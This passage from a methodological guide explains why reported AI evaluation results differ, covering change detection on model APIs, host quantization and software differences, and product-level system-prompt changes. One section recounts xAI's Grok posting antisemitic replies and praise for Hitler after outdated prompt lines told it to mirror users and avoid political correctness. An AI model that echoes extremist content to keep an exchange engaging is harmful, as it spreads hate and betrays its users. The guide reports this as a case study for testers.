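If two testers each sent one request at a random time in these two months, the chance that they would receive the same code is the sum of the squared shares of all the codes, which can't be larger than the share of the most common code. Even under the most stable name, their codes would differ at least 81% of the time. A reader who took a different code as a sign of a new model would wrongly conclude in most comparisons that the model had changed.

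The codes depend partly on the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its codes with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot it pointed to at the time, while the snapshots from May and November 2024 shared no codes with any other name. If a tester used the alias and kept the codes, those codes could help establish which snapshot answered. But differences between servers alone could explain the variety of codes under one name, and Ristea and Mavroudis did not analyze the answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored the output of gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025 and detected no change. Their monitoring covered an earlier period, so the two results can't be compared directly, but it would be odd if OpenAI had then begun to replace the weights of a 2024 snapshot every few days.

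OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses endpoint does not return it.

### Tracking log probabilities

A more reliable check is to send an endpoint the same trivial prompt at regular intervals and test whether the output has shifted. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens. If the probability of the top token falls from 60% to 55%, a tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 1,500 answers from each date to have a good chance of noticing, but a few answers may be enough with these log probabilities.

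The values fluctuate slightly even if nothing changes, because the servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the rounding. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore compare averages:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its log probabilities. Repeat this, for example, ten times.
2. Do the same on the later date.
3. For each token that appears in any answer, average its log probability on each date. If a token is missing from one answer's list, use the lowest value in that list.
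4. Compute S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages of token i on the two dates and n is the number of tokens.
5. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two equal groups and compute S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

A small p-value means that random fluctuation would rarely produce such a large difference, so the endpoint has probably changed.

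To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each, with changes ranging from barely noticeable to drastic. They trained some versions further on 1 to 512 example conversations, added random noise to the weights of others, and set a fraction of the weights to zero in others. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher difference score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the method always scores the changed model higher.

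Log probability tracking reached an average AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.670 for a test that compares the text of longer answers. The intervals around the two higher scores overlap, but tracking has a clearer advantage in detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed about one in sixteen and the text comparison about half. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a model through small added matrices and changed the weights far less in these experiments.

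Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly tracking costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the text comparison and $332 for the algebra questions. The $0.14 covers one request an hour, so collecting the ten answers for one side of a comparison takes ten hours. This is fast enough to find a lasting change, but a fault that lasts an hour would probably go unnoticed.

They then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged a suspected change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Fireworks had nine on its 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on its 19. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the suspected changes, though their users might expect particular stability because the weights are public.

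These changes are only suspected, because Chauvin and colleagues had no way to find out what had happened. When they wrote to four companies about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One change probably had little to do with the model's abilities, because the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed. This suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens.

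### Prompts on which two answers are nearly tied

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the model's answers. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick its most probable token. If one token is clearly ahead, a small change to the weights will not affect the answer, so a tester will not notice it. If two tokens are tied, tiny rounding differences decide between them, and the answer varies between repeated requests. Even a small change to the weights is then likely to break the tie, after which the model always gives the same answer. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio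 of a small change falls to zero for a prompt with one leading token and, for almost all changes, grows without limit if two or more tokens are tied.

Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so they turn out to be common. To find them, a tester sends thousands of one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer appears, and this record is the reference sample. Each later check sends the five prompts three times each and measures how far the answers have moved, using the total variation distance:

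TV = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

Here p(t) and q(t) are the shares of token t in the reference sample and the new answers. If the model used to answer "A" and "B" equally often and now answers "A" every time, the distance is 0.5.

One prompt is not enough to detect a change. An unchanged model that picks between two tokens at random will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. Under the simplest rule in the paper, a tester reports a change if any prompt has an answer on one date that is missing on the other. With five such prompts and three new answers each, this rule would give a false alarm in about three quarters of checks. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead average the distance over all five prompts. The probability that an unchanged model would repeat a single token three times on every one of them is about one in a thousand.

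On a larger version of TinyChange, with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that also uses only the model's answers reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT still scored 0.87 after a single training step. Log probability tracking costs about one-fifteenth as much as B3IT, but it sends one request an hour instead of 15, so the cost per request is similar.

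The field test of B3IT was smaller than readers may assume from its headline numbers. Chauvin and colleagues searched 93 endpoints for border inputs and monitored only the 53 where they found at least one. They checked these once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight of the 53 endpoints (15%) changed.

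One of the changes occurred because the host Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on 29 January 2026. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, calls this an entirely different model and notes that Together had announced the redirect. Two endpoints at other hosts changed while serving a DeepSeek model that Together had also redirected in January, but any connection is a guess.

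### What the monitors miss

Log probability tracking works only where the API returns log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, and 164 of the 710 that answered (23%) returned them. Providers can also block one-token requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

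B3IT has wider coverage. In a later search of 131 endpoints, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found border inputs on 76% without using any reasoning tokens. But they excluded expensive endpoints, so the search doesn't show how well the method works on the most capable models. Results can also vary by host. The earlier search found 50 border inputs on Anthropic's own endpoint for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but none on Amazon's after almost 15,000 requests.

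Reasoning models are harder to monitor because they may write hundreds of tokens before the answer. B3IT first tries to switch reasoning off. If that fails, it allows up to 2,048 reasoning tokens and reads the first word of the reasoning. This fallback makes each check more expensive and raised coverage only from 76% to 78%. The method could not be used on two endpoints because the reasoning was hidden. When reasoning can be switched off, the monitor tests the model in a different setting from the one the testers probably used, so it could detect new weights but might miss a change in how long the model reasons.

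A greater problem for safety tests is that both monitors use harmless prompts, such as a single letter. If a provider tightened the classifier that blocks requests about weapons, a refusal rate could rise from 71% to 94% and neither monitor would detect the change, because the answer to "x" would stay the same. The monitors can support a claim that the weights and serving software stayed the same, but comparing refusal rates also requires evidence about the safeguards.

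A detected change is not always relevant either. A monitor that can detect one training step will sometimes flag changes far too small to affect a benchmark score, and it can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. For example, Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor, a more expensive system that sends 800 short requests each time and compares the distributions of answers, flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. In controlled tests, the system immediately detected a new model version, lower numerical precision and different serving software, but it needed 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

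### When nobody monitored the endpoint

For most pairs of reports, there will be no monitoring record to consult. Regular testing with full benchmarks is expensive. One project ran them on five models four times a day, at $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. Leshin and colleagues publish their results on a website, Stability Arena, which is worth checking for the endpoint and dates in question. If it doesn't cover them, the reader can still work out a good deal about whether the model changed.

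The first sources to check are the provider's release notes, lists of retired models and incident reports, which usually make it possible to place both test dates on a timeline, as with the DeepSeek names above. The next are the testers' own logs. Many APIs return the name of the model that answered, and in the DeepSeek case this field revealed the switch. Testers often save it without mentioning it in the paper, so it makes sense to ask them for it. They may also have kept the time of each call and the number of tokens used. If the average answer suddenly doubled in length under the same settings, something probably changed.

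If the endpoint still exists and the testers saved their answers, someone can send the same prompts again and compare the new answers with both sets of old ones, using a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same source. There are three informative results:

- Today's answers match both old sets. The model probably stayed the same, although a short-lived change like GPT-4o's in April 2025 could have come and gone without affecting either test.
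- They match the later set but not the earlier one. The system probably changed between the tests.
- They match neither. The system has changed since the later test, and this says nothing about the period between the two.

If the old version is no longer offered but its weights are public, a tester can download them and run the model. For example, TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1-Terminus model with improved stability* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had released the weights of V3.1-Terminus. This recovers the weights but not the rest of the served system, so any remaining difference could come from the host.

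If none of this is possible, the field studies give a rough idea of how likely a change is. The log probability study found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 years of combined monitoring, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at a constant rate, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of at least one change in three months. The same calculation gives about 45% for the B3IT endpoints, partly because the two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds. OpenAI's endpoints had no detected changes in 6.9 years of combined monitoring, which is consistent with a chance of up to about 10% in three months. An unrecorded change is therefore a serious possibility after only a few months for an open-weight model on a third-party host. It is less likely for a dated OpenAI snapshot, though these figures don't cover changes to safety classifiers.

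Neither estimate can show whether a particular endpoint changed. If the question remains open, the reader should record the answer as unknown. Testers can spare readers this problem by collecting a reference sample on the day of the test. In the B3IT study, finding the border inputs and recording the reference answers cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

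## Checking the host and its numerical precision

Two testers who used the same snapshot in the same week may still have sent their requests to different hosts. This happens most often with open-weight models, whose hosts each choose their own hardware, software and numerical precision. Some closed models also have more than one host. For example, Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, and Amazon sells Anthropic's through Bedrock.

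### How rounding the weights changes an answer

A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 100 at 8 bits and about 50 at 4 bits. A host that quantizes the weights can serve the model on fewer chips and often faster, but quantizing introduces rounding errors.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 1.27 and another weight is 0.447. A simple method divides the range into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one. With 8 bits there are 127 steps between zero and the largest weight, each 0.01 wide, so 0.447 becomes 0.45. With 4 bits there are only seven steps, each about 0.18 wide, so 0.447 becomes 0.363. The error grows from 0.003 to 0.084.

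The model multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the products, layer after layer, until it has a score for every possible next token. The odds between two tokens A and B depend on the difference between their scores: p(A)/p(B) = e^(s(A) − s(B)). If A scores 5.0, B scores 4.9, and all other tokens have negligible probability, A has a probability of 52.5%. Suppose the weight above is multiplied by an input of 2 and the product is added to A's score. Rounding the weight to 8 bits raises A's score by 0.006 and its probability to 52.6%. Rounding it to 4 bits lowers the score by 0.17 and the probability to 48.3%, so at temperature zero the 4-bit model would answer B instead of A. If A had led by 2 points, the 4-bit model would still have answered A.

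In a real model, rounding errors across billions of weights partly cancel, and engineers usually keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. Most tokens also have a clear top candidate, so a short answer often comes out the same. Long outputs give the errors more chances to matter. If rounding caused a harmful slip once in 100,000 tokens, a 20-token answer would contain one 0.02% of the time, but 30,000 tokens of reasoning would contain at least one about 26% of the time. Fewer of those outputs would end up wrong, because models often correct their own mistakes. They have less opportunity to do so when using tools, since a tool call with one wrong character may fail.

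Hosts may also round the numbers in the cache, where the server keeps intermediate results for the earlier text, and errors there can affect every later token. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) presents six checks for companies that host Kimi, Moonshot's family of open-weight models. One check uses long answers to competition mathematics problems because, according to Moonshot, they expose cache bugs and quantization losses that short benchmarks miss. Moonshot does not report the size of those losses.

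Readers will mostly meet four formats. The last column shows what happens to the weight of 0.447 from the example.

| Format | Bits | How it stores a number | 0.447 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | Floating point: a sign, 8 bits for the magnitude and 7 for the digits | 0.4473 |
| FP8 | 8 | Floating point, usually with 4 bits for the magnitude and 3 for the digits | 0.4375 |
| INT8 | 8 | Equal steps, with one scale for a group of weights | 0.45 |
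| MXFP4 | 4 | Very short floating-point numbers, with one scale for each block of 32 | 0.5 |

A reader should compare the host's numerical precision with the model's native precision, because a 4-bit label doesn't necessarily mean that the host has degraded the model. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and hosts, gives the native precision of three open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format, for most of its weights and BF16 for the rest. GLM-5.2 uses FP8, an 8-bit format, and DeepSeek V4 Pro mixes 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. A host that serves gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4 is therefore using the model's native format, while a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.2 has lost precision.

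### Software and settings that differ between hosts

A model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens. A chat template, which developers usually publish with the weights, produces this string and marks where each turn begins. After the model answers, a parser in the host's software extracts any tool calls. An error in either step can look like a weakness of the model.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case at vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on it with the 4,000 requests that Moonshot uses to check hosts. On Moonshot's own API, the model had made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. On vLLM it made 248, of which 218 were valid. The engineer found three faults:

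- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security measure, it passed on only those settings that the template's code declared by name, and this one was missing from the declaration. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text and rarely called a tool.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a structured list, and the template then printed the list's raw code in the prompt.
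- The model sometimes labeled a call "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2". The parser failed on the shorter label and discarded the whole call.

After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007), with no change to the weights or their precision. More than 300 calls still failed, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model's output so that it can call only the tools in the request. The published weights don't include the Enforcer, so they can give different results from Moonshot's API even if both work as intended.

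Hosts also limit how much text a request can contain. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 17 endpoints for that model. Twelve accept a million tokens, and the other five accept between 262,000 and 524,000. Limits on answer length matter even more for reasoning models, because the reasoning normally counts toward the limit. In Stenstrom and colleagues' office benchmark, for example, one host stopped answers at 32,768 tokens.

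Other differences come from the decoding settings, which control how the model picks tokens. Two of these are temperature and top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens, up to a given total probability. If a tester doesn't specify the settings, the host's defaults apply. Moonshot AI investigated complaints about odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking and traced a significant portion to wrong decoding settings. Its own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons.

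Fixing all these settings doesn't guarantee identical answers, even at temperature zero. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. The number of requests that a server processes in one batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Leshin and colleagues, citing work by Thinking Machines Lab, attribute much of the variation between repeated answers to this effect. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't see or control. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Two testers who get different answers to the same prompt at temperature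 zero may therefore have used the same system, and a single run is only one sample of the answers it can give.

### Measured differences between hosts

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing an index of how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each endpoint preserves. It tests every endpoint on 500 tool-use tasks, run three times, and on 250 very hard exam questions and 25 questions about documents of roughly 100,000 tokens each, both run ten times. The three sets count equally. It runs the same tests on its own copy of the official weights, at the precision the developer recommends, and reports each endpoint's score as a percentage of this reference. Each endpoint runs with the highest reasoning mode, answer length and context window it supports, so testers who rely on default settings could see larger gaps than the index shows.

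Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference within its 95% confidence interval. For GLM-5.2, the endpoints with the tightest limits on answer length scored no more than half as high as the reference on the exam questions. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on the tool tasks, compared with 37% for the reference.

By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 15 hosts of that model.

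| Percentage of the reference | Hosts |
|---|---|
| 100–104% | Amazon Bedrock (104), Nebius (102), Baseten, CoreWeave and Crusoe (100) |
| 97–99% | SambaNova (99), DeepInfra and Scaleway (98), Azure and Parasail (97) |
| 90–93% | Novita (93), Cerebras (92), Groq (90) |
| 78–81% | Together AI (81), Google Vertex (78) |

Artificial Analysis plots an interval around each figure, which helps readers judge whether 97% is really worse than 100%. The gap between Vertex and Bedrock is much larger. If the reference solved 50% of a set of tasks, 78% of that would be 39% and 104% would be 52%. Two testers using these hosts could therefore report gpt-oss-120b scores 13 points apart on such tasks, even with identical methods.

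Failed requests can add to the gap. DeepInfra's endpoint reached 98% of the reference's accuracy, but in separate measurements of speed and reliability, 31.6% of its requests failed because of errors, rate limits or timeouts. Four other hosts had no failures. A tester who retries failed requests could get a normal score from DeepInfra's endpoint, while one who counts them as wrong answers could get a score almost a third lower.

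Precision probably doesn't explain the lowest scores in the table. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Together AI states that it serves gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, the format the reference mainly uses. Its endpoint still had the second-lowest score. Together may have changed its setup since they checked. But Artificial Analysis also points to other causes for this model: hosts parse tool calls differently, some endpoints reason far less at the same setting, and small context windows cut off long documents. The lowest-scoring endpoints for both GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many output tokens as the reference.

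A test from the month of gpt-oss-120b's release shows how quickly such figures go out of date. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses the company's results on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Several hosts had a median score of 93.3% over 32 runs, while Amazon had 83.3%, Azure 80% and CompactifAI 36.7%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's servers ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort although the testers had asked for high. Microsoft fixed this, and within days Azure scored 93.3%. Amazon's score had meanwhile slipped to 80%, and nobody had explained why. Fifteen months later, Amazon's endpoint was at the top of the index.

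CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, and its score is the clearest example in these results of what can happen when a host shrinks a model. It is weak evidence about ordinary quantization, though, because such compression can change much more than the number format. Willison concludes that customers may be unable to predict how well a host's endpoint performs even if they know its quantization.

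Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares hosts of Kimi K2 in more detail. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and measures whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's API, and what share of its tool calls have the right format. Moonshot expresses the first measure as an F1 score, which combines the share of the host's calls that match Moonshot's with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The table gives some results from the 15 November 2025 tests of the model's September 2025 version.

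| Endpoint | Tool calls made | Calls in the right format | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own API | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | 80% or more |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | 80% or more |
| Together AI | 1,266 | 72.0% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Because the model's choices are partly random, no host could expect a perfect F1 score. When Moonshot AI ran its own API repeatedly, its scores averaged 84%, and the lowest was 82.7%. The company therefore accepts anything above 80%. Without the reruns, a reader might have mistaken a host's 84% for a sign of a serious fault.

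The format errors matter most for agents. If 72% of calls have the right format and the errors are independent, about 96% of tasks with ten calls will include at least one bad call. Together AI, three other hosts and the two open-source programs vLLM and SGLang all scored between 72% and 76%. These hosts may have run standard software without anything like the Enforcer, which would explain their scores. Moonshot's advice to hosts fits this explanation because it covers using recent versions, renaming old tool-call labels and forcing the output into the right format, but not precision. Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own endpoint as the standard, but it publishes the code and half of the test requests, so anyone can repeat much of the test.

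A good tool-call score doesn't show that an endpoint behaves the same way from day to day. Leshin and colleagues monitored the same version of Kimi K2 in the same month and found that DeepInfra was the least stable host. Almost every check of its endpoint detected a change in the distribution of answers, while no check of Moonshot's endpoint did. DeepInfra's tool calls nevertheless all had the right format.

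Direct evidence from safety testing is sparse. On his personal blog, Nils Durner reports security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of gpt-oss-120b, on two combinations of graphics card and serving software. The results sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more, but because both the hardware and the software changed, the comparison can't separate their effects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instabilities at the API provider as the biggest source of evaluation errors.

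None of these comparisons isolates precision, but Leshin and colleagues did so in a controlled test of their monitor. They switched a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from BF16 to INT8 and changed nothing else. The monitor detected the switch immediately, which shows that 8-bit rounding can detectably change a model's answers. The test did not measure whether the answers became less accurate.

### What hosts disclose

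Abraham and Bucknall checked seven hosts: Amazon Bedrock, Azure, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Only Together AI states the precision of each model it serves, and the formats it lists include all four in the table above. They conclude that the other hosts could do the same and have chosen not to. This difference doesn't show in the total scores, because six of the seven hosts, including Together AI, got three of the four available points.

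Some hosts outside their sample seem to be more open. Artificial Analysis lists 17 GLM-5.2 endpoints, six of them with a precision label. Novita, GMI and SiliconFlow appear with FP8, the model's native format, while Nebius and DeepInfra appear with FP4 and Parasail with NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. The other eleven have no label. One of them is Together's, and Together discloses its precisions elsewhere, so a missing label doesn't mean that the host keeps the precision secret. A label is only the host's own claim, so stronger evidence requires a statistical comparison with the published weights, such as Model Equality Testing, or a content hash, such as Replicate's.

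### Closed models with more than one host

Outsiders cannot run a closed model for comparison, but some differences between its hosts are public. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have. If one group tests a GPT-5 model on Azure and another tests it through OpenAI, the first group may mistake refusals by Microsoft's filter for refusals by the model. A report on tests run through Azure should say whether the filter was on and how the testers counted blocked requests.

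Hosts also retire models at different times. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it on Bedrock until 10 September, 143 days later. The gap was longer for Cohere's Command R. Cohere retired the March 2024 version in September 2025, but Bedrock served it until August 2026. These dates can help identify the host when a report doesn't name it. If a tester ran Claude 3 Haiku in June 2026, the answers can't have come from Anthropic's own API. The later Bedrock date also gives other testers more time to replicate an old result, though not on the system that Anthropic ran.

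### Choosing a host and checking it against another

The safest choice for a new test is the developer's own endpoint or the published weights at their native precision. Artificial Analysis publishes the software versions and main launch settings of its reference copies of open-weight models. Other testers can reuse these settings and versions. A test of what customers get from a particular host has to use that host, and the report should name the host alongside the model.

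The tester should also use a single host. Resellers such as OpenRouter can send requests for one model to several hosts, so a score may be an average over all of them. OpenRouter has a setting that limits requests to a named host, and Moonshot AI's instructions for testing other companies' endpoints include it. If a report names only OpenRouter, readers can't tell which host ran the model.

The record should give the precision, or state that the host does not disclose it. It should also include the input and output limits, the decoding settings, the number of failed requests and, for a self-hosted model, the versions of the serving software and the chat template.

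The last step is to rerun part of the test on a second host. Long tasks and tasks that use tools are the best choice because they are most likely to reveal differences between hosts. The tester should also run the same tasks twice on the first host to see how much results vary on a single host. Since both hosts get the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree help show which host is better. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 200 tasks, and the second host fails 22 of the 30 while the first fails 8. If the hosts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time, so the host probably matters. Testers should read the terms of service first, because some hosts restrict such comparisons. Abraham and Bucknall note that Together AI's terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

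If the hosts do differ, the saved answers often point to the reason.

| What the second host's answers show | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Many stop at the same length, in the middle of the reasoning | Limit on output tokens |
| The reasoning is much shorter at the same effort setting | Whether the host applies the effort setting |
| Tool calls are missing or appear as ordinary text | Chat template and parser |
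| The model calls tools that the request did not offer | Whether the host restricts output to the listed tools |
| Answers to long documents are empty or ignore part of the text | Context window |
| Answers look normal, but more of them are wrong in long tasks | Decoding settings, then precision |

Precision is the last thing to check because the other causes are easier to confirm. Testing it properly requires running the published weights twice with the same software and settings, once at the native precision and once at the lower one. Only the host can do this for a closed model.

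Readers who can't rerun the tests can still look up published comparisons of the two hosts from around the time of the tests. If the hosts differed by 20% on similar tasks in the same month, a gap of that size between the reports needs no other explanation. If both hosts matched the reference, the next places to look for the cause are the instructions, tools and grading.

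## Checking the instructions, effort, tools and grader

Two testers can query the same snapshot on the same host and still give the model different instructions, amounts of computing or tools. Testers choose most of these settings in an API test, but in a chat app or coding product the provider chooses many of them and may change them between test dates. The testers can also grade the same answers by different standards.

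### How a system prompt changes behavior

The probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens depend on its weights and on all the text so far, including the system prompt. A new line in the system prompt therefore changes these probabilities even though the weights stay the same. For example, an instruction to keep answers short makes the model more likely to stop after any given sentence. Monitors that track an API would not detect a new line in the system prompt of the provider's app.

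In July 2025, a few lines of instructions changed the behavior of xAI's Grok, which also answers posts on the social network X as @grok. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored a set of outdated instructions. They stayed in use for 16 hours, and on 8 July the account posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behavior, and blamed three lines. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to go along with extremist posts in a thread when it should have refused to respond.

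Outsiders have only the company's account of these experiments. If it is right, a tester who used @grok on 6 July and another who used it on the morning of 8 July would have described two very different chatbots. xAI traced the fault to the code behind @grok, so someone who tested Grok through the API on 8 July might have noticed nothing wrong.

### Which prompts outsiders can read

Most developers don't publish their system prompts. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, covers eight developers. Only Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their leading systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not, though some may have changed their practice since November 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in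 a report on each model, but that report goes to the EU's AI Office, so it may not help outside testers.

Anthropic has published the prompts for its apps since August 2024. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had counted three updates each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all under unchanged model names. The published text left out descriptions of the model's tools, which also affect its behavior. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* cover the API and refer readers to separate logs for the apps and Claude Code, so anyone dating a change needs the log for the product in question.

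xAI publishes its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, a practice it began after two unauthorized prompt changes. The collection includes text that xAI adds in front of requests to Grok models on its API. A tester who sent no system prompt to Grok may therefore have tested it with one anyway.

The published prompt isn't always the one in use. xAI blamed the July 2025 episode on a line about political correctness, but Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* notes that this line does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. Willison attributes such gaps to xAI's manual process for updating the collection. Days later, xAI did log a change there. Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought, and Willison (2025) found a new line telling it to rely on its own analysis. In about May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party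 tracker, listed the latest change as six months old. xAI may have left the prompts alone during that time, or it may have stopped publishing the changes.

### Chat apps and APIs

Researchers usually test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, but most people use the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, warns that apps may add moderation filters and system-prompt rules that adapt to the user's tone. An API test of how a model treats a distressed user could therefore miss behavior that app users encounter, or find behavior that they never see.

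*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven chat systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest models on the API. The testers matched each pair using the providers' documentation, the names in the app and release information. For example, they matched "Gemini 3 Flash Fast" in the app with gemini-3-flash-preview at a low thinking level, so "Fast" stood for an effort setting as well as a model. They concluded that the API scores were not a reliable guide to the apps. Some of the differences could come from different weights, since providers rarely reveal which checkpoint answers in an app.

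*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires through both their apps and their APIs. The API versions scored lower on aggression and hostility. Questionnaires designed for people are an unreliable measure of a language model, and the comparison can't show which part of the app caused the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an API test shows a model's worst behaviour.

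### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The best-documented example of a product changing while its model's weights stayed the same is Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets Claude read and edit files and run commands. Claude Code sends its requests to the same API that other customers use, but it adds its own system prompt, chooses the default effort and decides which parts of the earlier conversation the model receives. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes, which also affected two related products, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, but not the API.

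The first change was deliberate: on 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort had performed only slightly worse, with much shorter waits. Users disagreed with the change. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

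The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can see why it made an edit. To make it cheaper to resume old sessions, Anthropic decided on 26 March to delete the older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but had less and less record of its reasons, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also prevented the server from reusing stored input from the previous request, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

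The third change was a system-prompt instruction, added on 16 April, that told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks without finding any loss. During the investigation, it removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

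| Dates in 2026 | Default Claude Code session with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Medium effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium effort; lost reasoning after an idle hour |
| 7 to 9 April | High effort; lost reasoning after an idle hour |
| 10 to 15 April | High effort; none of the three problems |
| 16 to 19 April | High effort; limits on answer length |

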